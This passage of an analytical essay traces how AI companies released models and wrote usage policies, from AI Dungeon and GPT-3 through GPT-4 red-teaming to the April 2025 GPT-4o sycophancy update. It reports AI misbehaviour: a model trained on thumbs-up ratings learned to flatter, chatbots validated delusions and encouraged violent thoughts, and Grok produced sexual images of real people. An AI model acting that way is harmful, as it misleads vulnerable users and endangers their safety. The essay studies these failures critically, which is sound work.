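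Some players had not written the text that got them banned. Players discovered that Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories that included such material. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data too, so the game kept producing forbidden scenes on its own. OpenAI had held Latitude responsible for the content, and Latitude had passed that responsibility on to the players. Latitude later apologised and accepted blame for the rushed filter and the poorly screened data. The stories were fiction, and none of these reports identifies a real child as a victim. The best-documented harm was to players who were shown such scenes without asking for them, or who lost their accounts or their privacy.

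In August 2021, Latitude ended the manual reviews and agreed with OpenAI that one of Latitude's own models would answer any request that set off OpenAI's filter. Those answers would be slower but subject to Latitude's looser rules. The change reduced the number of wrongly blocked stories, but it also moved part of the problem off OpenAI's model without necessarily reducing it. Some players had already left for NovelAI, a rival that used an open-weight model, where OpenAI could not monitor them. According to Utah Business, NovelAI's chat server grew from zero to more than 6,000 members within days, before even a test version of the product existed.

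### From a waiting list to a public launch

Despite this episode, OpenAI kept widening access. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list for GPT-3, which OpenAI (2021) attributed to progress on its safeguards, including a free content filter for developers. It also banned adult content, including sexual fiction about adults, mainly because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. OpenAI said it meant to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its filters improved.

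OpenAI ended its review of applications a year later. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025), from 25 October 2022 developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval. From 9 November they no longer had to register their applications, and OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. It launched ChatGPT three weeks later, on 30 November.

ChatGPT would have had trouble passing the 2020 review, because users could type anything and no employee checked the replies before users read them. But it had safeguards that the first GPT-3 lacked. OpenAI had trained it on human ratings to turn down inappropriate requests, and a separate filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content. OpenAI (2022) warned that the model would still sometimes follow harmful instructions, and that the filter would miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

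OpenAI called ChatGPT's launch in 2022 a free research preview and hoped for feedback on problems that it was "not already aware of". It was particularly interested in harmful replies that could occur in ordinary use, without anyone trying to trick the model, and offered up to $500 in API credits through a feedback contest. This was a good focus, given the psychological harms that came to light later, although users could only report harm that they recognised.

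The scale of ChatGPT's launch surprised OpenAI. The blogger Simon Willison quotes an account in which some employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI's president announced that it had passed one million within five days. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. A company that intends to learn from a small release before a large one has to be able to keep the first one small, for example by capping the number of accounts.

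OpenAI's competitors had chosen to wait. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* notes that DeepMind had decided against releasing a similar chatbot, Sparrow, for security reasons, and that Google was trying out its LaMDA model in a test environment. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it releases new systems "cautiously and gradually" to a steadily broadening group, which is a fair description of how it released GPT-3 but not ChatGPT.

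### Six months of testing GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was already testing it when the company released ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes the model's risks and the measures OpenAI took against them.

OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, disinformation, law and health care to probe GPT-4 for weaknesses. They tried early versions with few safeguards and later ones with more, and OpenAI used their findings to build automatic tests and retrain the model. For part of the retraining, OpenAI used GPT-4 to classify each reply by picking the description that fitted from a written list, such as "a refusal in the desired style" or "containing disallowed content". OpenAI then rewarded the model in training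 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe.

By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm. OpenAI still called its safeguards limited and in some cases brittle, and it had designed and tested them mostly in English. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

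OpenAI lists twelve areas of risk in the card:

- false statements that the model makes up
- harmful content, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm
- bias and unequal quality of service
- disinformation and influence operations
- conventional and unconventional weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky new behaviours, such as seeking power
- interactions with other systems
- economic effects
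- acceleration, meaning a race between AI developers that lowers safety standards
- overreliance on the model

Several later harms appear here in some form. Fraud is covered under cybersecurity. The testers found that GPT-4 could draft realistic deceptive messages if it had background knowledge about the target, and one tester used it to write tailored emails to a company's employees. OpenAI did not consider it a ready-made upgrade for fraudsters because it struggled with factual tasks such as listing targets, though that weakness gave little protection to people a fraudster had already chosen.

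OpenAI also expected requests for help with planning violence and trained the model to refuse them. Its account of enforcement describes penalties ranging from warnings to temporary suspensions to bans. The account doesn't address whether a company should tell anyone else about a user who seems dangerous, a question that came up later.

OpenAI treated self-harm as a type of content and tested how often the model produced forbidden text when given prompts designed to elicit it. In the card's example, the release version declines to help and urges the person to talk to a professional or someone they trust, which is a clear improvement. But OpenAI acknowledged that its assessment of harmful content did not consider the context of use. Such a test cannot detect a conversation that goes wrong over several weeks while each reply looks acceptable by itself.

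The passage on overreliance comes closest to describing the psychological harms of 2025. In it, OpenAI warned that people may trust the model too much, overlook its mistakes and lose skills. To prevent dependency, it urged developers who build on its models to consider how a change in the model's style, tone or apparent personality might affect users. Sycophancy appears only in a footnote, which describes it as a tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer and says this tendency can get worse in larger models. Neither the passage nor the footnote mentions the user's mental health.

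The choice of experts may help explain the gap. OpenAI named health care among their fields, but not psychiatry. It wrote that its way of finding testers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. More months of the same testing might not have helped much with a danger that nobody had been assigned to test for.

### Did release teach more than research?

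In its 2022 retrospective, OpenAI claimed that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". It repeated the argument a year later, writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

The claim is most convincing when applied to how common each kind of misuse is. Researchers can test whether a model will write a racist fantasy by asking it to, but that won't tell them how many customers will want one. Walton admitted that Latitude had not expected so much pornography, and it is hard to see how a laboratory test would have predicted a share of 31%.

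The claim is weaker when applied to discovering which kinds of misuse exist. OpenAI had listed spam as a possible misuse before it had many customers, and players of AI Dungeon had reported the game's worst content when it still ran on GPT-2. OpenAI already had real users through the game but could not learn from their use without monitoring it, and more than eight months passed between the game's switch to GPT-3 and OpenAI's discovery of the problem.

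There is also evidence that real use improved later models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as false, and it took most of its examples for teaching refusals from customers' actual requests, with their consent. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world. OpenAI did not separate the effect of this data from the effect of a stronger model, so the contribution of ChatGPT's and GPT-3's release to the improvement could be anything from small to decisive.

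Even if the claim is right, it does not justify a launch like ChatGPT's. The retrospective came out eight months before ChatGPT and drew on a period in which OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live. Its finding about output length came from a pilot with a small number of customers. The retrospective's lessons support limited releases at least as well as public ones.

OpenAI published too little for outsiders to check the claim. "Hundreds of actors" could mean 300 out of 30,000 developers, which is 1%, or 300 out of a million people who used the developers' products, which is 0.03%. OpenAI did not break the number down by type of misuse, estimate how many cases it had missed, or give violation rates for its pilot on long texts. It later described individual cases, including abuse by state actors that it disclosed jointly with Microsoft. Such reports help others recognise similar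 attacks, but they don't show how frequent the attacks are.

To test the claim, outsiders would need a count of incidents by type, the number of users, and a record of which types OpenAI's researchers had predicted before launch. In March 2022 the company said it was "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents this year". A year later it was still calling, in the GPT-4 system card, for more concrete measurements of how common risky behaviours were across different models.

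## How Anthropic and OpenAI name harms in their rules

Counting incidents by type requires a list of types, and Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own. The list also affects what a company notices, because its staff build detection programs for the harms on it. In 2022, OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to act on misuse for which it had no clear policy.

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) outlines a framework for the whole range of harms, from biological weapons to fraud. It has five dimensions, each of them a kind of effect:

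- physical: effects on bodily health and well-being
- psychological: effects on mental health and thinking
- economic: effects on money and property
- societal: effects on communities, institutions and shared systems
- individual autonomy: effects on personal decisions and freedoms

For each dimension, Anthropic considers factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would reach, who they are, how long it would last, how feasible it is to reduce, "causality" and "technology contribution". Anthropic lists these factors without defining them. "Technology contribution" presumably means how much more someone can do with the model than without it, and "causality" presumably means how directly the model's reply leads to the harm.

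These dimensions classify harms by their effects, whereas usage policies mostly list acts, such as fraud. A successful fraud has an economic effect on the victim and often a psychological one. Classifying by effect makes the framework more consistent than OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, which mixed a field (cybersecurity), a type of content (hate speech) and a habit of users (overreliance). Autonomy is the least familiar dimension. It allows Anthropic's staff to count a model pushing someone into a decision as a harm, even if that person loses no money and stays healthy.

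### From the framework to rules, training and enforcement

Anthropic calls the framework a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. Its staff consider the likelihood and scale of misuse when they write the usage policy and decide how to enforce it. For some catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, the company has set thresholds, and a model that crosses one must have certain safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 framework has no such thresholds for economic or psychological harm. That is understandable, because testers can check whether a model has a particular dangerous skill, but they can't tell from a letter alone how much harm it will do, since that depends on who opens it.

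Anthropic looks for gaps in its policy by asking outside experts on subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health what worries them, and then testing the model with difficult prompts. It uses the results to shape its policy, training and detection systems. Before the 2024 American election, for example, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to learn when Claude might give voters outdated information. It then added a banner that sent people with election questions to TurboVote, a service that provides official information.

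Anthropic also used the framework to guide enforcement when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. Staff considered which programs the model might use, and saw a risk of fraud in banking software and of targeted deception in messaging tools. Tests before launch showed that the ability could increase spam. Anthropic set stricter thresholds for enforcement, built new detection methods and added a way to turn the ability off for suspicious accounts.

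Anthropic used the framework in training to weigh the harm of answering against the harm of refusing. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals after changes in how the model handled ambiguous requests. The company says strong safeguards remained in place but gives no matching figure for harmful replies, so readers can't tell whether those increased. It is also unclear whether the staff needed the framework's five dimensions to reduce refusals.

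### A request for messages to people in debt

Suppose a debt collection company asks Claude to write text messages to 5,000 people who are behind on their credit card payments. The company attaches what it knows about each person and wants the messages to be as persuasive as possible.

Economically, a person who pays avoids further interest and perhaps a lawsuit, but someone who pays with the rent money may lose their home. The psychological effects include shame and fear. A debtor too frightened to dispute a mistaken bill also loses some autonomy. Physical harm is less likely, though a few people might go without medicine to pay. One company's messages probably have little effect on society.

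The most important factor here is the affected population. Everyone on the list has money trouble, so a vulnerability that is uncommon among the general public is almost universal in this group. Claude would contribute to the harm only indirectly, because the company decides what to send and the debtor decides whether to pay. Claude can easily reduce the harm by writing honest messages that give the balance, offer a payment plan and explain how to dispute the debt.

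The technology's contribution is harder to judge, since collectors were sending letters before language models existed. Suppose, as an illustration, that a standard letter would lead 100 of 5,000 recipients (2%) to pay with money they need for rent, and that tailored messages would raise this to 150 (3%). The campaign would then harm 150 people, 50 more than it would have without the model. Anthropic lists both scale and technology contribution as factors but doesn't explain how to combine them.

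Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits practices that exploit people because of their "specific social or economic situation", and gives "abusive debt collection" as an example. It also prohibits intimidation and products that use manipulative techniques to impair decisions. Claude should therefore not write a fake court summons or a threat to tell a debtor's employer about the debt. But the policy doesn't exclude any line of business as such, so Claude can write a polite payment reminder for a collector. When a model is used to help approve a loan or set its terms, the policy also requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation and the applicant to be told that AI was involved. These extra requirements don't apply to asking for repayment.

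Other messages are harder to classify. The collector may know that one debtor has just had a baby, and ask for a message that mentions how hard it is to rent a larger flat with bad credit. Everything in the message could be true. The framework tells employees to consider her distress and the benefit of paying early, but assigns no weight to either, so two careful employees could reach opposite decisions. They also can't tell from the request whether she owes the money. A charity that wants debtors to call its free advice line might send an almost identical request.

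The framework is more helpful for choosing a safeguard. A batch of 5,000 messages about flats that each use a private worry looks harmful, even though a single one looks harmless. This is a reason to review the whole account, as Anthropic does for computer use, instead of relying on the model to refuse individual messages.

### OpenAI's list from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's February 2023 usage policy listed forbidden uses. These included types of content such as malware, whole industries such as dating apps, and two categories defined by their effects: activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and activity with a "high risk of economic harm". The examples of the economic category were multi-level marketing, gambling, payday lending, and automated decisions on who qualifies for credit, jobs, education or public assistance. The policy had no category for psychological harm, although OpenAI's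 2020 rule for GPT-3 had mentioned it.

OpenAI rewrote the policy in January 2024, saying it wanted to make the rules clearer and more specific to each service. It also removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept noticed the removal, which OpenAI did not list in its changelog.

OpenAI's October 2025 version applied one set of rules to all its products, under four headings: protect people, respect privacy, keep minors safe, and empower people. Economic harm was no longer a category. Real-money gambling moved to "protect people", and automated decisions about credit or jobs moved to "empower people", which banned making them without human review. Payday lending and multi-level marketing were no longer named. A payday lender's advertisement might still break the rule against exploiting "people's vulnerabilities", but OpenAI did not define a vulnerability, so the rule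 was less clear on this point than the old list.

OpenAI also dropped some rules unrelated to money. The 2025 text has no general ban on adult content and no longer requires chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI system. Anthropic still requires this of consumer chatbots. OpenAI's 2025 text also gives suicide, self-harm and disordered eating a separate entry, whereas the 2023 text listed them as examples of physical harm.

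The current version took effect on 20 November 2026. Where the 2025 text restricted the automation of high-stakes "decisions", OpenAI now restricts high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions. The change suits models that can file a form or move money as well as recommend doing so. The 2025 rule on advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, covered the "provision" of that advice. The new rule covers building or offering tools that give it to others, which makes it clearer that a tenant may ask ChatGPT about her own lease. Police work now needs OpenAI's approval, as national security work already did. OpenAI can also exempt partners from some rules case by case.

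A new fifth heading covers training other models. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to train substitutes for its products, and argues that such training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. The risk is real, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competition, and it applies even if the rival model has excellent safeguards.

None of these versions covers users who are harmed by an ordinary conversation. A usage policy is poorly suited to preventing this because it governs what users do, such as harassing a neighbour, rather than what the model does, such as flattering a user. Anthropic's policy has the same limit. Its section on "psychologically harmful conduct" covers users' actions, such as bullying someone, promoting anorexia or asking for methods of self-harm. Anthropic can address sycophancy only through its own training, testing and product design. The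 focus on users can even make a person in crisis the one who breaks the rules, and OpenAI has since used that argument as a defence in court.

### Google and xAI

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter than Anthropic's and gives more weight to intent. Most of its rules on misleading content apply only if the user acts "in order to deceive". Google may also make exceptions for education, science or art, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. According to Google's help page on enforcement, also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email.

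Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. xAI (2025) told users they were free to use the service "as you see fit", as long as they were "a good human", obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected the company's guardrails, and then gave a few lines of examples. The company is now called SpaceXSI, and its newer policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) is about twice as long and drops the phrase "as you see fit".

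The four companies all prohibit the sexual exploitation of children, fraud and phishing. They differ more on other uses:

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting someone's money trouble | Banned, with examples | Covered by the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | No specific rule, but bans on fraud and intimidation | No specific rule, but bans on fraud and "abusive" activity |
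| Honest political campaigning | No ban | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Sexual fiction about adults | Banned | No general ban | Banned if made for sexual gratification | No general ban |
| Automated decisions about loans | A qualified person must review them | Human review required | Human supervision required if the decision could harm someone's rights | Banned |

A company can also use its rules to place responsibility on users. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X asked Grok to alter photos of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. xAI's policy already prohibited sexualising children and showing people "in a pornographic manner", and X responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal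 content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. But Grok had produced the images, and X could change what it produced. By mid-January, X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, welcomed the change but continued investigating whether X had assessed the risks and protected its users. Its director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, had already said in Ofcom's announcement that platforms had a duty too, and "must protect people in the UK". The European Commission also opened proceedings. Ofcom's case was still open in mid-October, and the Commission's in early December.

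### Categories from research and law

Researchers had proposed a broader list before any of these policies took their present form. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- harm from false or misleading information
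- malicious uses
- harm from interaction between people and computers
- effects of automation, unequal access and environmental costs

A usage policy deals mainly with the fourth area, malicious uses. In most of the others, harm can occur without anyone breaking a rule. For example, a model can give a false answer to an honest question, or use a lot of electricity while answering it. The fifth area, harms from human-computer interaction, came closest to describing the psychological harms seen in later years. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people who treat a model as human may trust it too much or confide in it, and that others could exploit that trust. Few members of the public had used such a model in 2021, so this was a forecast. It was more accurate than the companies' 2023 policies would suggest.

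The European Union's AI Act turned some harms into legal categories. Its ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, covers only AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion rule prohibits systems that distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

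The European Commission published guidelines on these bans the same month. Under them, the bans do not cover lawful persuasion. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance under the guidelines depends on its severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how lasting and reversible it is. Anthropic's list of factors is similar but omits reversibility, which would matter to a debtor who could lose a home. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets desperate people in poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory loans.

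The companies seem to have taken some of their wording from the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's phrases "specific social or economic situation" and "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" nearly match the Act's. OpenAI's policy contains close versions of several of the Act's other bans, such as those on social scoring, inferring emotions at work and at school, and predicting crime from personal traits alone. The policy's changelog lists an update to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the Act's bans took effect.

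But the companies did not copy the law's threshold of significant harm. Anthropic prohibits manipulative products whether or not they cause such harm, so its rule as written is stricter than the law. In the example of the new mother, a European regulator would have to show that the message impaired her decision and was likely to harm her significantly, while Anthropic would only have to decide that the collector was exploiting her situation.

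The law is stronger in two other respects. The most Anthropic can do is close the collector's account, while the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law can also apply to the company that supplies the system as well as to its customer. Because an effect is enough, a company could in principle break the rule if its chatbot manipulated a user, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. It is uncertain how courts would treat a model that merely learned to flatter, since the law also requires a technique that is deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative.

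After the Grok images, the European Union added a much simpler ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A second provision covers child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that suppliers must build in adequate technical protection, such as abuse detection, before they offer a system in the EU. This ban should be far easier to enforce than the one on manipulation, because a regulator needs only the image and the lack of consent, without having to prove significant harm or show that anyone's decision changed.

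### How much outsiders can check

Critics say that such lists are vague and differ between companies, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows its own list.

Vagueness in a rule is sometimes useful. "Be a good human" gives a customer almost no guidance. A rule against exploiting vulnerabilities gives a little more, and it lets a company act against schemes that nobody predicted. A purely specific list would miss such schemes, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. The best solution is probably a broad rule with detailed examples and exclusions. Anthropic's current policy does this for high-risk advice. For instance, a qualified person must review a personal recommendation to buy a particular fund, but not a general explanation of how investing works. The policy gives much less detail on what makes a message manipulative. The European law is also vague on that point, but regulators and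 courts have to interpret it in public, while a company interprets its own policy in private.

Differences between companies' rules are partly a matter of taste. A company may reasonably decide not to produce erotic fiction, and users who want it can go elsewhere. Such differences are more troubling when the harm falls on third parties, because a collector whom Anthropic turns away can try a competitor with a looser rule. Different categories also make the companies' records hard to compare. If Anthropic reported 500 cases of abusive or predatory practices and OpenAI reported 300 cases of fraud and scams, readers couldn't tell which company had the larger problem. The five dimensions of harm could in principle serve as a common standard for such reports, but only if companies agreed on how to classify a case that belongs in several of them.

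The third complaint is too sweeping, because outsiders can check the text of a policy. ConductAtlas, for example, archives companies' terms and checks them for changes daily where it can. Its *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page includes Anthropic's latest rewrite, captured in October, three weeks before it took effect. Such archives matter because a company's own summary can leave out an important change, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

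Outsiders can also test whether a model does what the policy forbids. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media for families, tried Grok through its app, its website and X, and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. Ofcom planned an audit of Grok for February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. These tests work well for images, where a single reply can prove the violation, but less well for the debt messages, because a tester would have to judge whether a true sentence is exploitative.

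The complaint applies most strongly to enforcement. An outsider with a test account cannot see how many real users break a rule, how many the company catches or how many it punishes by mistake. The outsider also cannot see whether Anthropic's staff used the seven factors in a particular case, or how they weighed them.

A legal duty to report on risks doesn't automatically solve this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle studied X's three annual reports under this law and found that none of them assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its network. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission could settle that point in its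 pending decision, which would stop platforms from choosing which products to leave out.

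## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: psychological harm from ordinary use

In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model OpenAI had launched in May 2024, made the chatbot flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The flattery was dangerous even when users broke no rules and meant no harm, because the chatbot agreed too readily with people who asked it for advice.

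OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April and blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account on 2 May.

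About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of exposure affected many people. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so a user whose business plan suddenly received lavish praise had no way of knowing that ChatGPT was now praising everyone more.

### How approval became a training signal

To make a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The resulting model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

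The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intended it.

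### Why the launch went ahead

Before a launch, OpenAI runs a model through fixed sets of test prompts, which it calls offline evaluations. The April update generally did well on these, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written standard for its models' behaviour discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had treated flattery as a matter of the model's personality, which it reviewed less formally.

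The company also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The trial users seemed to like the update, but the trial measured much the same thing that the new training signal had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. Trying an update on a small group first protects later users only if the company measures the problems the update is causing.

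The best warning came from employees who chat with each new model before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed a few people's unease against the update's good test results and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

The choice was understandable, since a company that stopped for every vague doubt would rarely release anything. But OpenAI could have followed up the doubt with little effort. Sycophancy was common enough that testers could have given the old and new versions a few hundred descriptions of bad ideas and counted how often each version approved. The episode is therefore weak support for the view that only a public release can reveal such problems. OpenAI says it did learn from real use how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal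 advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

### How agreement can hurt someone

According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The most serious danger is that a model confirms a user's delusion, a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence.

An adviser's agreement is informative only if the adviser would have objected to a false claim. Suppose a sensible friend agrees with 90% of true suspicions and 30% of false ones. The friend's agreement triples the odds that a suspicion is true. A sycophantic model might agree with 95% of true suspicions and 90% of false ones, so its agreement should raise the odds by only about 6%. But a woman who gives the model's agreement the same weight as the friend's will triple the odds each time it agrees. If she starts out 1% sure that her colleagues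 are spying on her and counts each round of agreement as new evidence, she will be 21% sure after three rounds and 71% sure after five.

People do make this mistake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A model labelled each message using a list of 28 behaviours. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. About one in three messages in which a user admitted to violent thoughts drew encouragement from the chatbot. Since the researchers selected people who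 had already come to harm, these figures don't apply to ordinary users. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more sycophantic these chats were than chats that ended well.

A London hospital case illustrates the danger for someone who is already ill. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that such cases generally combine a vulnerable person, intensive use, and a model that flatters and makes things up.

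Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations supports the idea that models do more damage by endorsing users' beliefs than by inventing false ones. Sycophantic validation was the most common way a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the user returned with further suspicions. Some users acted on what they came to believe, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator.

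Agreement can also support a reckless decision by someone who has no fixed delusion. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A model that responds with friendly curiosity may reinforce the idea. It should instead explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and suggest rest.

Dependence develops more slowly. Some of the heaviest users in the Claude study asked the model whether to shower or eat first. Others sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such regretted or out-of-character actions in 0.018% of conversations.

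### Why a thumbs-up is a poor measure

Users rate a reply within seconds, but the damage from a bad decision may take weeks to appear, and a user whom the model has misled may never find out. In the Claude data, conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was much lower when users had acted against their own values, often because they had already expressed regret. Ratings therefore reflect harm mainly when the user has recognised it, which someone with a growing delusion is unlikely to do.

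Companies also train separate models to predict which replies people will prefer, and use the predictions as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that undermine the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This did not change the share of harmful replies much. Selecting for raw user approval would probably have done worse, but a company that wants less sycophancy has to directly reward replies that aren't sycophantic.

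OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users come to regret. It would help less with dependence, because a person can stay satisfied with a chatbot for months while it slowly replaces their friends.

### Long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after reports of people who had used ChatGPT in acute crises, among them Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The post reports that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could lose their effect as a conversation grew, which makes the problems above worse. ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

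OpenAI did not explain in detail why this happens. One plausible reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so hundreds of messages in an intimate or conspiratorial tone increasingly influence what it writes. If developers train and test a model mostly on short exchanges, they will also learn little about how it behaves 300 messages in. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked.

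The people most at risk are also likely to have the longest conversations. Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue for much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or affection. They could not tell whether these messages prolonged the conversations or were a result of their length.

### How many people are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, contains the company's estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, which gives the following numbers of people:

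| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The number of people affected over a year could be much higher than in any one week, since different people may be in crisis at different times.

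OpenAI itself says the estimates are fragile. If 0.05% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else would flag about 0.07% of users, and over 40% of those flags would be mistakes. A slightly stricter or looser classifier would change the result considerably.

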